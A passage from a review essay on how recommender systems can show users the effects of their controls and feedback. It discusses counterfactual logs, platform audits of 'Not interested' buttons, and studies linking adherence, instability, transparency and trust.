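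However, both groups watched their edits take effect, so the study shows only that one live interface was better than another. The treemap's advantage may also have little to do with showing people the impact of their edits. The questions about control were mostly about how well people could tell the system what they wanted, and the largest gap was on whether it let them say what they liked or disliked (4.47 compared with 3.65).

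Kunkel and colleagues included a test with right answers, which is rare in this field. They showed participants three preset profiles and asked which news source had the most influence. Treemap users answered correctly 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for slider users, and finished faster. Yet slider users rated their system's transparency slightly higher (4.29 vs. 4.03), so the questionnaire did not reveal that they had more trouble reading the profiles. The test measured only whether participants could read a profile, not whether they could predict how an edit would change the feed.

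### Control over input, process and output

Users can also change how a recommender works, or rearrange what it produces. Ain, Chatti and colleagues, in *Designing and Evaluating an Educational Recommender System*, offered all of these options on CourseMapper in 2024. Students on this platform mark concepts in their lecture slides that they did not understand, and the system recommends videos and articles about them. The researchers added three levels of control:

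- **Input:** choosing which marked concepts count, and how much.
- **Process:** picking one of four algorithms and weighting the factors that rank the results, such as views or likes. A bar beside each slider shows the effect of a change immediately.
- **Output:** sorting and saving recommendations, and marking them as helpful or not.

Thirty students from the researchers' current and past courses tried all three levels in individual video calls of about 90 minutes. On a 5-point scale, they rated control at 4.16, transparency at 4.20, satisfaction at 4.26 and trust at 3.90. Students who felt more in control also tended to find the system more transparent and, to a lesser extent, to trust it and be satisfied with it. But every student had all the controls, so these scores can't be compared with scores from students who had fewer. A student who liked the platform, or wanted to please a researcher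 who had taught them, might have rated everything highly.

The team's 2026 experiment was much stronger because Ain and colleagues randomly assigned the 184 participants to four versions. The basic version only let people mark concepts, and each of the other three added one level of control.

| Average rating | Basic | Input | Process | Output | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 0.033 |
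| Transparency (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 0.518 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.97 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 0.965 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.56 | 0.547 |

The only significant difference between any two versions was in perceived control, between the input and output versions (p = 0.030). None of the added controls made people feel significantly more in control than the basic version did, and people who could sort and save recommendations rated their control slightly lower than people who couldn't. Many of them wanted more control over the concepts the list was based on. With 46 people per version, the study could easily have missed differences smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

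When asked whether being able to control the recommender had influenced their trust in it, 74 percent of the input group, 65 percent of the process group and 74 percent of the output group said yes. But the question invited agreement, and these groups barely differed from the basic group in how much they trusted the system, so people can believe that control has increased their trust when it has not.

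In the basic version, 76 percent said they had a sense of control, mostly because the videos matched the concepts they had marked. Someone who marks "loops" in a Python course and gets a video about loops can see the effect of their feedback. In the input version, one participant described playing with the sliders "to see what differences it made". Seeing the effect may therefore have mattered in every version, but the experiment never varied it separately from the controls. The bars in the process version, for example, came with sliders and a choice of algorithms that the basic version lacked.

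### Does understanding lead to control, or control to understanding?

Three of these studies used structural equation modelling, which fits a network of proposed effects to people's answers, to work out how the outcomes affect one another. The models differ on the direction of the effect between transparency and control. In the model by Knijnenburg and colleagues, understanding the system makes people feel in control, and the model by Kunkel and colleagues also has transparency affecting control. In the 2026 model by Ain and colleagues, feeling in control makes the system seem transparent. This improves the perceived quality of the recommendations, which builds trust and then satisfaction. Control influences trust in this model only through transparency and quality.

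All three teams report that their models fit the data well, but a good fit doesn't show which perception influences which. Random assignment supports the arrows from an interface to people's answers, but the arrows between answers rest on correlations within a single session. In the 2026 data, perceived control and transparency had a correlation of 0.63, which would be the same whichever influenced the other. People who enjoyed the videos might also have rated everything more generously, which would raise the correlation.

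Designers have a stake in whether understanding leads to a feeling of control or the reverse. If understanding comes first, an impact display should make people feel more in control by showing them how their edits work, but if control comes first, a better slider might achieve as much without a display. An experiment that varies only the display could help to settle this. Schaffer and colleagues came closest to doing this with an editable profile, but they asked about neither transparency nor control. In the 2023 maths experiment, the chart raised perceived transparency but not perceived control. This counts somewhat against the idea that understanding comes first, but the questions about control were too unreliable to rule it out.

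The link between transparency and trust is also unsettled. It was the weakest relationship in the 2024 CourseMapper study, where Ain and colleagues suggested that too many controls might overwhelm people and reduce trust. But in the larger 2026 sample, the correlation was 0.63, as strong as the one between control and transparency.

### Editable profiles written in words

Recent systems describe the user's profile in ordinary language instead of embeddings, which people can't read. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) proposes adding a written, editable profile to existing collaborative filtering models and lists greater trust as a possible benefit. However, the CourseMapper experiment found no significant gain in trust.

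Meta already uses such profiles on a large scale. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which lists a person's inferred interests and lets them add or suppress some. Accepted edits immediately change the interests the recommender uses. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent of the listed interests as accurate.

Guo and colleagues distinguish between a profile that people can read and one that affects their recommendations, and they tested the second directly. They measured how often a newly added interest was followed by at least one matching video later the same day. They then switched off parts of the system, one after another, for randomly chosen groups of users. Removing the extra ranking points for new interests lowered the same-day rate by 8.7 percentage points, removing reserved places near the top lowered it by 11.1,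 and removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by 13.7. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but the drops show that the edits affected what people received.

This is better evidence of actual control than the smaller experiments provide. It does not show whether people noticed the matching video in their feed or connected it with the interest they had added earlier.

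## Logs of past influence and the controls on large platforms

When people edit a profile, they can watch the list of recommendations change, but the effect of a like on TikTok is much harder to see. A log is meant to show users how their actions over days or weeks changed what the platform recommended. To design a good log, designers first have to decide what it should compare.

### What a truthful log has to compare

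Suppose football makes up 20 percent of the carbonara viewer's feed in May. At the end of the month she taps "Not interested" on five football clips, and in June the share is 12 percent. A simple log would credit her taps with the whole drop of eight points. But the football season ended in May, and without the taps the share would have fallen to 15 percent anyway. The comparison she needs is:

effect of an input = feed with the input − feed without the input

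This gives 12 − 15, a drop of three points. The simple log has the same weakness as other before-and-after comparisons.

The feed a user would have seen without the input never existed, so somebody has to construct it. Kaplan and colleagues did this from outside TikTok with their cloned accounts. To check that the cloning worked, they made four clones of an account used to watch cooking videos and fetched the next 200 videos for each without scrolling, since scrolling would have counted as feedback. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and far more than the feeds of accounts with no history.

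In another test, two cloned accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them and two marked them "Not interested". Cooking then made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16 percent for those that skipped and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. Compared with continued watching, skipping reduced cooking's share of the feed by about 48 percent and the button reduced it by 84 percent.

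A before-and-after log could have exaggerated the effect of skipping. Elsewhere in the study, an account that watched every cooking video it came across had a feed that was 44.5 percent cooking. If the clones started from about that level, the log would have shown a fall from 44.5 to 16 percent, a relative drop of 64 percent, as the effect of skipping. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, perhaps because the clones didn't inherit the searches the researchers had used to start the original account.

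TikTok would not need clones, because a platform can run its recommender twice for the same user, once with the full history and once without the five taps, and compare the two lists. This comparison is reliable for the next list but becomes less so over time, because people react to what they see. For example, the feed without the taps might have included a compilation of goals, and nobody knows whether the viewer would have watched it and so been shown more football. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem because their accounts followed fixed rules.

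Chance also matters, because two accounts with the same history still get different videos. If football makes up 15 percent of a feed on average, 200 videos will contain about 30 football clips, give or take five. The viewer's taps lowered football's share by three percentage points, or six clips in 200, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance in one comparison of that length. Each feed would need about 2,000 videos for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A platform can reduce this random variation by using the same candidate videos and random choices in both runs, but outsiders can't.

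The calculation is harder still if the viewer also started swiping past football in June. Suppose football would have made up 15 percent of her feed without the taps or the swipes, 13 percent with either one alone, and 12 percent with both. Removing the taps would raise the share from 12 to 13 percent, so they seem to account for one point, and so do the swipes. But together they lowered the share by three points, so the log would leave one point unexplained.

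One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each input with the average of what it adds across every possible order of the inputs. The taps add two points if they come first and one if they come second, so they get 1.5, and so do the swipes. The credits now add up to the total effect, but explaining 20 inputs would require the platform to calculate over a million versions of the feed. Developers can estimate the credits from a sample of those versions, though users could then mistake the estimates in the log for exact figures.

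Reporting an average effect would be easier. A platform could ignore "Not interested" taps from a randomly chosen one percent of users, measure how much more of the topic they see than other users do, and tell everyone else what the button typically does. Guo and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they switched off parts of Instagram's system for random groups. The message would be true on average but might be wrong for a particular viewer, and the one percent would not know that their button did nothing.

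*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) offers a less demanding basis for a log. It models how personalised a feed is from how closely its items are related, and proposes using the results to explain why people received a particular video. This method can show that a baking video resembles the carbonara video the viewer liked. But the baking video may have been popular enough to reach her anyway, so a log based on resemblance would tend to overstate her influence.

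### A diary with nothing behind it

The Data Diary is a mock-up of a log that researchers have shown to users. It is part of the experimental interface in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, which appeared at a conference in April 2026. The researchers built the interface in Figma, a design program, to look like TikTok. People could move its sliders and open its menus, but no recommender responded to them. The researchers call the interface a "provotype", a prototype meant to provoke discussion rather than to become a product.

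The diary lists recent actions, such as searches, skips and newly followed creators. Beside each action, it shows how that action changed the kind of content recommended and how often that content appeared. It goes back only about three months, to protect privacy and keep the list short.

Icons on the posts show what currently influences the feed. Each icon's colour shows which kind of data did most to bring the post into the feed, such as blue for demographics and green for interactions like clicks and likes. Hovering over the icon shows the approximate size of that contribution. In the settings, sliders change the weight of five kinds of data: demographics, search history, interactions, stated interests and the activity of friends or similar users. Someone who sets interactions to "high" should then see more green icons, so the icons also serve as an impact display for the sliders. A working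 version would have the same problem as the taps and swipes, because several kinds of data often contribute to a post's place in the feed and there is no single correct way to split their contributions into percentages.

The interface also let people make recommendations depend more on recent or older behaviour, mix random posts into the feed ("Adventure Content"), add posts that challenged their views, and save groups of settings as modes for different moods.

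Nineteen people, aged 28 on average, tried the mock-up in 75-minute video calls. The researchers recruited them through acquaintances and referrals. Twelve were students, mostly in fields such as computer science and communication, and seven worked in technology, research or design. Nearly half had studied or worked on related topics such as transparency or privacy. Before the call, participants rated the recommenders they already used, taken together, on transparency and control. After exploring the mock-up, they answered the same questions about it.

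On a 5-point scale, participants rated the mock-up higher than their usual apps for transparency (4.63 against 2.95) and control (4.51 against 2.77; both p < 0.001). The test statistics imply that all 19 participants found the mock-up more transparent, and that 18 felt it gave them more control while the other saw no difference.

The comparison is the weak point, because participants rated a mock-up that could not fail against their memories of several real apps, including those apps' failures. The mock-up produced no real recommendations, so nobody could move a slider and see whether the feed improved over the next week. When participants agreed that it allowed them to influence its recommendations, they were rating how they expected it to work. A researcher had also just walked them through each feature and asked which one they would keep. The scores show that people like the idea of such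 an interface, but not that a working one would raise perceived control by 1.7 points, or what the diary contributed.

Participants' comments about their usual apps are more useful. Thirteen guessed how those apps behaved or worked it out by watching what happened, and nine deliberately chose what to click on to train the system. Seven suspected that apps listened to their conversations with friends. Three said they felt empowered when an action produced an immediate, noticeable change, which a log covering several weeks can't provide.

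Participants disagreed about the diary. Five found it particularly transparent and informative, and some compared it to self-tracking or to an app that tracks spending. Five felt uncomfortable or watched. Five complained that they could do nothing with the information, and asked to edit or delete entries, or to stop particular ones from influencing the feed. Several would have preferred a weekly or monthly summary to an exhaustive list. When participants named the one feature they would keep, Adventure Content and the saved modes got seven votes each, so the diary got at most five.

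Reactions to the icons were also mixed. Four people praised them for making the effect of their adjustments tangible. Others doubted that anybody would want to check percentages while browsing. One suggested showing a short breakdown after each like instead.

### Being watched and being able to act

Unlike the other impact displays, such as previews of articles the user might get, a log shows that the platform has been keeping records. One participant felt a "rebellious vigilance" on seeing these records. Two others accepted the discomfort because they now knew about the tracking. One of them said, "even if it is scary, I'd rather not be in the dark."

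This unease may arise even when the design is sound. If a platform records every skipped video, a person who learns this from a diary understands the system better and may reasonably trust it less. A display that leaves people comfortable could mislead them more. One participant said that having so many controls made her think less about whether the company sold her data and more about how to adjust her feed.

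Participants compared three situations: being told nothing, being told how their data was used without being able to change it, and having both information and control. They agreed the first was the worst. The second reassured some people that the platform was hiding nothing, but it was "still frustrating when powerless to act", and one participant thought that a disclosure people couldn't edit could make them feel more watched. Four said that transparency became powerful when they could act on it. For the diary, this suggests a button beside each entry that cancels its influence. The platform would then have to work out what the feed would be like without that action, which it also needs to do to keep the log accurate.

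Four of the same researchers had designed an experiment to separate these situations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, describe five versions of a news site:

- headlines with no information about how the site chose them
- a notice about the use of personal data, which people could only read
- a notice that let them accept or refuse the use of their data
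- a read-only notice, followed by a choice of how much of the news the AI should recommend, from 0 percent upwards
- a notice they could accept or refuse, followed by the same choice

Each participant would see one version and then rate perceived control, transparency and trust. Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of the notice, and comparing the second with the fourth would measure the added effect of control over the outcome. Every version with that control also has a notice, so the design can't test whether the control works as well alone.

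All five versions led to the same 12 headlines, which the researchers had chosen in a pre-test with 55 people to interest Democrats and Republicans about equally. Keeping the headlines constant makes sense for comparing how people feel about the process, but it makes the choice of percentage a sham control, since someone who asked for no AI recommendations got the same news as someone who asked for only AI recommendations. Any rise in perceived control would come from having been asked, and the experiment could not show what happens when people see that their answer made a difference. Wu and colleagues described the design while they were still collecting data. Their target of 500 participants, or 100 per version, would be enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations.

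Controls can raise perceived control without any record of their effects. *Out of control?* reports an experiment in which 248 people used a news recommender, and those who could adjust its settings felt more in control. As in the CourseMapper study, the researchers varied the controls, not whether people were shown the controls' effects.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) describes a prototype assistant from Xiaohongshu that shows users an observation about them and lets them respond immediately. It appears after the user has scrolled past about 20 posts. It might say that the feed is 75 percent food and fashion and that the user tends to pause on travel posts, then offer options such as "more travel" or "less food". After one further question, it replaces 20 to 30 percent of the posts at each refresh and tells the user in a sentence that it has started to mix in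 travel.

In early interviews with 12 people, several were surprised by how one-sided their feed was, and one hadn't noticed pausing on travel posts until the assistant mentioned it. They were more curious than the diary's critics had been, perhaps because the observation came with something they could click. Nine of the 12 preferred the assistant to comment after several minutes of browsing, and one said that comments after every refresh would feel like somebody looking over their shoulder.

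A laboratory study with 28 people then compared the assistant with several alternatives. Its users explored 7.4 categories of content on average, compared with 4.1 for users of a chatbot that waited for them to write first. The study tested the whole assistant, so it can't show how much the description of the feed contributed. The researchers chose gradual mixing because sudden changes felt disorienting, but it makes the system less transparent because people can't easily connect a change they hardly notice with their request. The assistant describes the feed only before the request. Adding a description afterwards, with the old and new shares side by side, would create a simple log.

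### Do the buttons change enough to be worth showing?

A log is pointless if the controls on large platforms have no effect. *Does this button work?*, published in September 2022 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reached roughly that conclusion about YouTube's controls. It drew on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension and used YouTube as usual. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every recommended video. Clicking it activated one of YouTube's own buttons, which the researchers had assigned to each person at random.

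Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if research assistants and a machine learning model judged it similar to a video the person had already rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. Someone who would otherwise have seen nine unwanted videos would see eight after pressing "Not interested", and could not notice the difference without a record of the video that was held back.

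Automated accounts produced a very different figure on the same platform. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) collected the data for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to half an hour per video, on one of four topics, including left-wing politics and militant atheism. It then repeatedly used one method to get rid of the topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. The 2026 audit of TikTok found an effect of similar size.

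| Audit | Who pressed "Not interested" | What the researchers counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, YouTube | Volunteers, whenever they wished | Recommendations similar to a rejected video | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube | Automated accounts, repeatedly | Videos on the topic on the homepage | 88% |
| Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok | Automated accounts, on every cooking video | Cooking videos in the feed | 84% |

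The audits measured different things, so their figures don't contradict each other. The automated accounts only objected to one topic. Mozilla's volunteers objected occasionally, and may have kept watching similar videos or also pressed YouTube's own buttons. The button can evidently have a large effect, but most of that effect disappears in ordinary use. An accurate log would therefore show a large change to a persistent user and a small one to most people. It might help most people by showing them which of their other actions had reduced the button's effect.

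The effect of these methods depends on where the recommendations appear as well as on the user. Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods made much difference to the videos YouTube suggests beside the one being watched. Watching 40 videos on a topic hadn't changed those suggestions much either. A log that showed an 88 percent reduction would also need to show that it applied only to the homepage.

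The two YouTube studies also differ on which button works best. In Mozilla's study, "Don't recommend channel" was almost four times as effective as "Not interested", whereas Liu and colleagues found "Not interested" more effective. This may be partly because Mozilla focused on videos similar to a rejected one, which often come from the same channel. In its example, a person who rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough was still getting videos with nearly identical titles three months later. Blocking the channel would presumably have stopped most of these at once.

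Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. Forty-four percent didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew, 83 percent had used it against unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, below "Don't recommend channel". The test with automated accounts ranked the two buttons the other way round, but Mozilla's experiment ranked them as the users did, so users may have judged their own experience quite well.

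Effects can also wear off, and Kaplan and colleagues tested this in the last part of their audit. After an account had skipped a topic or marked it "Not interested" over 200 videos, one copy of the account kept doing so and another went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a relapse if the second copy then got significantly more of the topic. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. Sports betting came back less often than cooking or fitness.

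The word "relapse" suits someone trying to give up betting videos, but an account used to watch every cooking video gives the recommender new evidence of an interest in cooking, and it would be odd if its recommendations didn't change. Users may not see their viewing as new evidence. One of Mozilla's participants complained that unwanted videos always return because "the algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long." If the log recorded that betting clips came back after the user had watched four of them to the end, the user would have a better explanation than forgetfulness and something they could do about it.

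All of these figures describe platforms at one moment. YouTube's buttons may work differently now than they did in 2022, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that TikTok may adjust how strongly it responds to negative feedback. Their test accounts also had only one interest and never replaced it, though a real person might. A log could not reuse numbers from an audit and would have to calculate new ones.

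### What the platforms show now

Platforms have recently added more ways to steer a feed than ways to see the result. In December 2025, Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, the app's short videos. This is the editable list of interests whose effects Guo and colleagues measured. The company extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, so one request now applies to all three.

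Since the June update, a post that Instagram recommends because of a listed interest can also carry a tag such as "From Running". Tapping the tag leads to related posts or to the settings. For somebody who typed in "running" the day before, the tag comes close to an impact display because it marks posts that match the request. The system that Xu and colleagues built at Meta similarly labels posts with users' written requests.

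The label still doesn't show what the running videos displaced, or whether some of them would have appeared without the request. The list also mixes topics people have added with topics Instagram has inferred, and the announcement describes the same kind of label for both. The effect of asking for less of something is harder to show, because a clip that doesn't appear can't be labelled. An estimated count might work instead, such as 12 fewer football clips this week than the user would have seen without the request.

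TikTok introduced a comparable control, Manage Topics, in 2024, according to Search Engine Land. On 20 December 2022, it had begun to show a question mark that tells users why they got a video, Dazed reported. The reasons include previous interactions. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* describes the tool as welcome but limited in language and scope. Like other explanations, the tool doesn't show what effect a particular tap had.

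Outside researchers have also brought steering by written request to TikTok. *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm* describes a chatbot that reorders the videos on the For You page by rating keywords and matching them to what the user asks for. People can see the new order soon after they ask, as with Schnabel and colleagues' instant updates. None of these features compares the resulting feed with the one the user would otherwise have had.

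European law doesn't require that comparison. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, note that the move from chronological to algorithmic feeds led to regulations demanding more transparency and control for users. In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and list any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let people switch between them in the part of the app that shows the content.

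The duties in Article 27 concern how the system works for everyone. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a similar public description, tells readers that they can sort reels by date or mark one "Not interested". A platform could meet all the requirements of Article 27 without ever telling the carbonara viewer how her five taps affected the football in her feed.

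## When visible effects disappoint and trust falls

An accurate display can show users something unwelcome. Suppose the carbonara viewer mutes football, and a panel then shows her next twenty videos. If six of them are still about football, the problem is poor adherence, because the change falls short of her request. If the football is gone but so are the travel videos she enjoyed, the problem is instability. Without the panel, she might have missed either failure.

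Most research on how people react to such failures comes from studies of software that sorts documents, emails or images. Users of this software can easily check whether it did what they asked, and an impact display lets users of a recommender do much the same.

### Scoring a change against the request

A topic model is software that finds themes in a collection of documents by looking for words that tend to occur together. It presents each topic as a ranked list of words, such as "court, law, justice". In an editable topic model, people can add, remove or reorder the words and merge or split topics. Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, proposed a score for how well a model carries out such requests. For changes to a ranked list, it is:

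control = actual change in rank / expected change in rank

The score also works for other ranked lists. For example, if an app ranks a viewer's interests and she drags gardening from sixth place to second, she expects it to rise four places.

| Where gardening ends up | Calculation | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4 / 4 | 1 | Exactly what she asked for |
| 4th | 2 / 4 | 0.5 | Half of it |
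| 6th | 0 / 4 | 0 | Nothing |
| 7th | −1 / 4 | −0.25 | The opposite |
| 1st | 5 / 4 | 1.25 | Too much |

Software can work correctly and still get a low score. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a user wants to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where the word ranks 1,035th. The constraints method pushes every occurrence of the word towards the topic, but the word is so rare in the articles that it rises only to 631st. If the user wanted it ranked first, the score is 404/1,034, or about 0.39. The informed priors method changes the model's starting assumptions enough to outweigh the articles, and ranks the word first.

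The second method isn't always better. Kumar and colleagues simulated users editing topics from 7,000 news articles. When the simulated user tried to create topics from random, unrelated words, constraints scored 0.08 for adherence and the two versions of informed priors scored 0.98 and 1, but full adherence meant building a topic that made no sense. In general, informed priors followed requests more closely, while constraints produced more coherent topics. A recommender faces a similar choice when someone asks for more gardening videos and the app has few good ones.

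Instability needs a separate score. *Digging into User Control*, a 2020 study by several of the same researchers, takes the top 20 words of each topic the user did not edit, calculates the share that disappeared after the change, and averages those shares across the topics. In the viewer's app, muting football might replace three of the top 20 cooking videos, one of the top 20 travel videos and none in two other topics. Instability would then be (0.15 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05.

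### What people noticed when they edited topics

In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues tested the three models with 100 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork, because simulated users don't get annoyed. Participants imagined they were writing a travel blog post about common complaints. They spent about half an hour improving ten topics that a model had found in 9,178 negative tweets to airlines, and they could undo any change. The researchers analysed data from 95 people, with 31 to 33 using each model.

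| | Constraints | Informed priors, version 1 | Informed priors, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured adherence | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Perceived adherence (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Measured instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Perceived instability (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Average wait for an update | 19 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |

People noticed when the tool followed their requests poorly. Their ratings of whether it made the requested changes differed significantly between the models (p = 0.042), though the difference would not be significant after a strict correction for the nine ratings in the survey. The evidence is stronger for single operations. With constraints, reordering words had almost no effect on average (a score of 0.06), and people rated its adherence at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 4.9 and 5.2 for the other models (p = 0.003).

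Yet people missed a failure that was harder to check. When they created a topic with constraints, one model included only about half of the words they had asked for, while the others included them all. People still rated this operation about 6 out of 7 with every model. They could see at a glance that one word hadn't moved, but they had to compare two lists to find that several were missing. A recommender that highlights changes would make that comparison for the user, so it would probably expose failures that people now overlook.

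People disagreed about whether instability was a problem. Differences in perceived instability between the models were not significant, perhaps because the actual differences on screen were small. In the less stable models, an average edit replaced about two of the 20 words in each topic the person hadn't edited, compared with fewer than one in the most stable. Twelve people said the instability was unexpected, but only two listed it among their dislikes, and two others listed it among the things they liked. One thought it was "cool" that the word list updated by itself, while another, who had removed a word and then found it in a later topic, wrote "bad ML!" Unrequested changes seem to bother people most when they undo earlier work or spoil something that was already good.

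The study doesn't show that either failure reduces trust. Trust averaged 5.3 out of 7, and neither trust nor frustration differed significantly between the models. But with about 32 people per model, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. People using constraints stopped a few minutes sooner on average (p = 0.048), and Smith-Renner and colleagues suspect that some gave up because the model seemed to ignore them. The most common complaint was about slow updates rather than either failure. Slow updates bothered 42 people, twice as many as the lack of control did.

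*PILOT*, a small study of feeds, links adherence to trust more directly. Six of its ten participants noticed a problem by reading their feed, and each time the system had changed the feed in the right direction but by too much. Participants lost trust when they tried to fix a problem and the fix failed. One participant's trust rose after the system once correctly acknowledged what they had meant by pressing a button.

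Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend explaining why a model can't carry out a request, and letting users lock parts they want to keep. The viewer could then lock travel before muting football. They also suggest what they call superficial adherence, where the word moves on screen but the underlying model stays the same. This may be harmless when the user wanted the word list itself, but it would suit a recommender badly, because a video app would mark football as muted while continuing to recommend it.

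### Requests that recommenders get backwards

Recommenders can fail in the same ways. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested film recommenders that use a written profile. The researchers added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of something, such as a genre or films in which the dog dies. The recommender then ranked 100 films, half of which matched the topic. The researchers measured how much the added sentence changed the chance that a randomly chosen matching film would rank above a randomly chosen non-matching one, and averaged this change over 940 simulated requests for more and 940 for less.

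One recommender ranked films by how similar their embeddings were to the profile's. When the profile included a request for less of a topic, the chance of the recommender suggesting films about that topic rose by 4.7 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, makes the profile more similar to films about it.

The other recommender, which used a language model to score each film, moved films in the right direction, but not far. Requests for less of a topic lowered the chance by 2.7 points on average, and by only 0.1 points for films in which the dog dies. Much of the problem was missing information, since the average reduction grew to 16.8 points when the researchers added to each film's description whether it matched the topic. The language model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and a larger one would probably contain more information about the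 films.

This test involved no people, but it shows how a preview could help. A user who asked for fewer dog films and saw them rise in the preview could withdraw the request and use a filter instead.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for side effects on the user's other preferences. They ranked the film the user actually watched next among 50 films that a request should have affected equally. Its rank changed by about three places or fewer on average. This suggests that the requests left other preferences mostly intact, although large moves in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

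Some instability is unrelated to the user's request. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, found that altering one random interaction by one user in the training data could drastically change the recommendations of all users. If an app retrains its model overnight and then highlights everything that changed, a viewer who muted football may think the mute caused changes that came from another user's click. A fair measure of instability, like an accurate log, would leave out changes that would have happened without her request.

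### Expecting improvement without giving feedback

A visible effect can also disappoint because people expected too much. For *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020, each with 180 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that a classifier had labelled "hockey" or "baseball". The classifier in the first experiment was trained on 16 emails and was 76.5 percent accurate in testing, while the one in the second was trained on 200 and was 94.4 percent accurate.

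Half of the participants saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the label. The researchers asked some participants for no feedback, some to confirm or correct each label, and others to name three words the classifier should use. The researchers told them that the classifier would take their feedback into account only after all 20 emails, but never applied it during the study. The results therefore concern being able to give feedback rather than seeing it work.

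With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting (both p < 0.001). Being able to give feedback reduced frustration (p < 0.001) and increased trust (p = 0.015). Explanations without feedback were therefore the worst combination, but only because the two effects added up. The interaction between explanations and feedback was not significant, so the results didn't support the researchers' expectation that people would be frustrated by seeing errors they couldn't fix. Participants mostly complained about the errors themselves. Of those who saw explanations, 81 percent thought the classifier wasn't good enough, compared with 26 percent of the others.

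With the stronger classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who had neither task nor explanation, which was the only clear difference in trust. The first group may not have wanted to do detailed work without knowing why it was needed.

Many people expected the classifier to improve regardless of what they did. In the first experiment, 76 percent of those who named words expected better performance on new emails, as did 59 percent of those who corrected labels and 47 percent of those who gave no feedback. When the researchers asked how the classifier would now label an email it had got wrong, 53 percent of people who had given no feedback expected the correct label. One participant in the second experiment believed such programs simply improve with practice.

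These expectations matter for impact displays because the visible benefit of feedback depends on how good the system already is. After the experiments, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to see what it would have done. Naming words raised the weaker classifier's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on average, or about 77 more correct labels among the 796 test emails. It raised the stronger classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 points, or about 11 emails. People using the stronger classifier would have found a display of these gains much less impressive. Similarly, when a recommender already predicts a viewer's tastes well, another like may produce little visible change.

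### Correcting faces and choosing words

In those experiments, the chance to give feedback increased trust in the weaker classifier. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found the opposite with a different task in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). They analysed data from 153 people who reviewed 90 images in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. About half of the participants had to fix its mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and added 45-second pauses to make this believable. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and were told their answers would go to the researchers.

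The researchers had drawn all the boxes themselves, so the corrections changed nothing. They had also decided in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70 to 90 percent, stay at 80 or fall from 90 to 70. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less (p < 0.01), by about 0.45 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic, and estimated its accuracy to be lower. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to gain trust if the system improved after their feedback, but the direction of the change in accuracy had no significant effect on trust. People who saw accuracy rise did agree more strongly that the system used their input correctly than people who saw it stay constant.

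Their explanation is that correcting a mistake makes it memorable. Deleting a box drawn around a tree and redrawing it around a face takes longer than approving a correct box, so people spend more time on the error. The extra effort may also have irritated them. But only the people who corrected boxes believed that the system was learning, so they could also have been disappointed to see errors continue.

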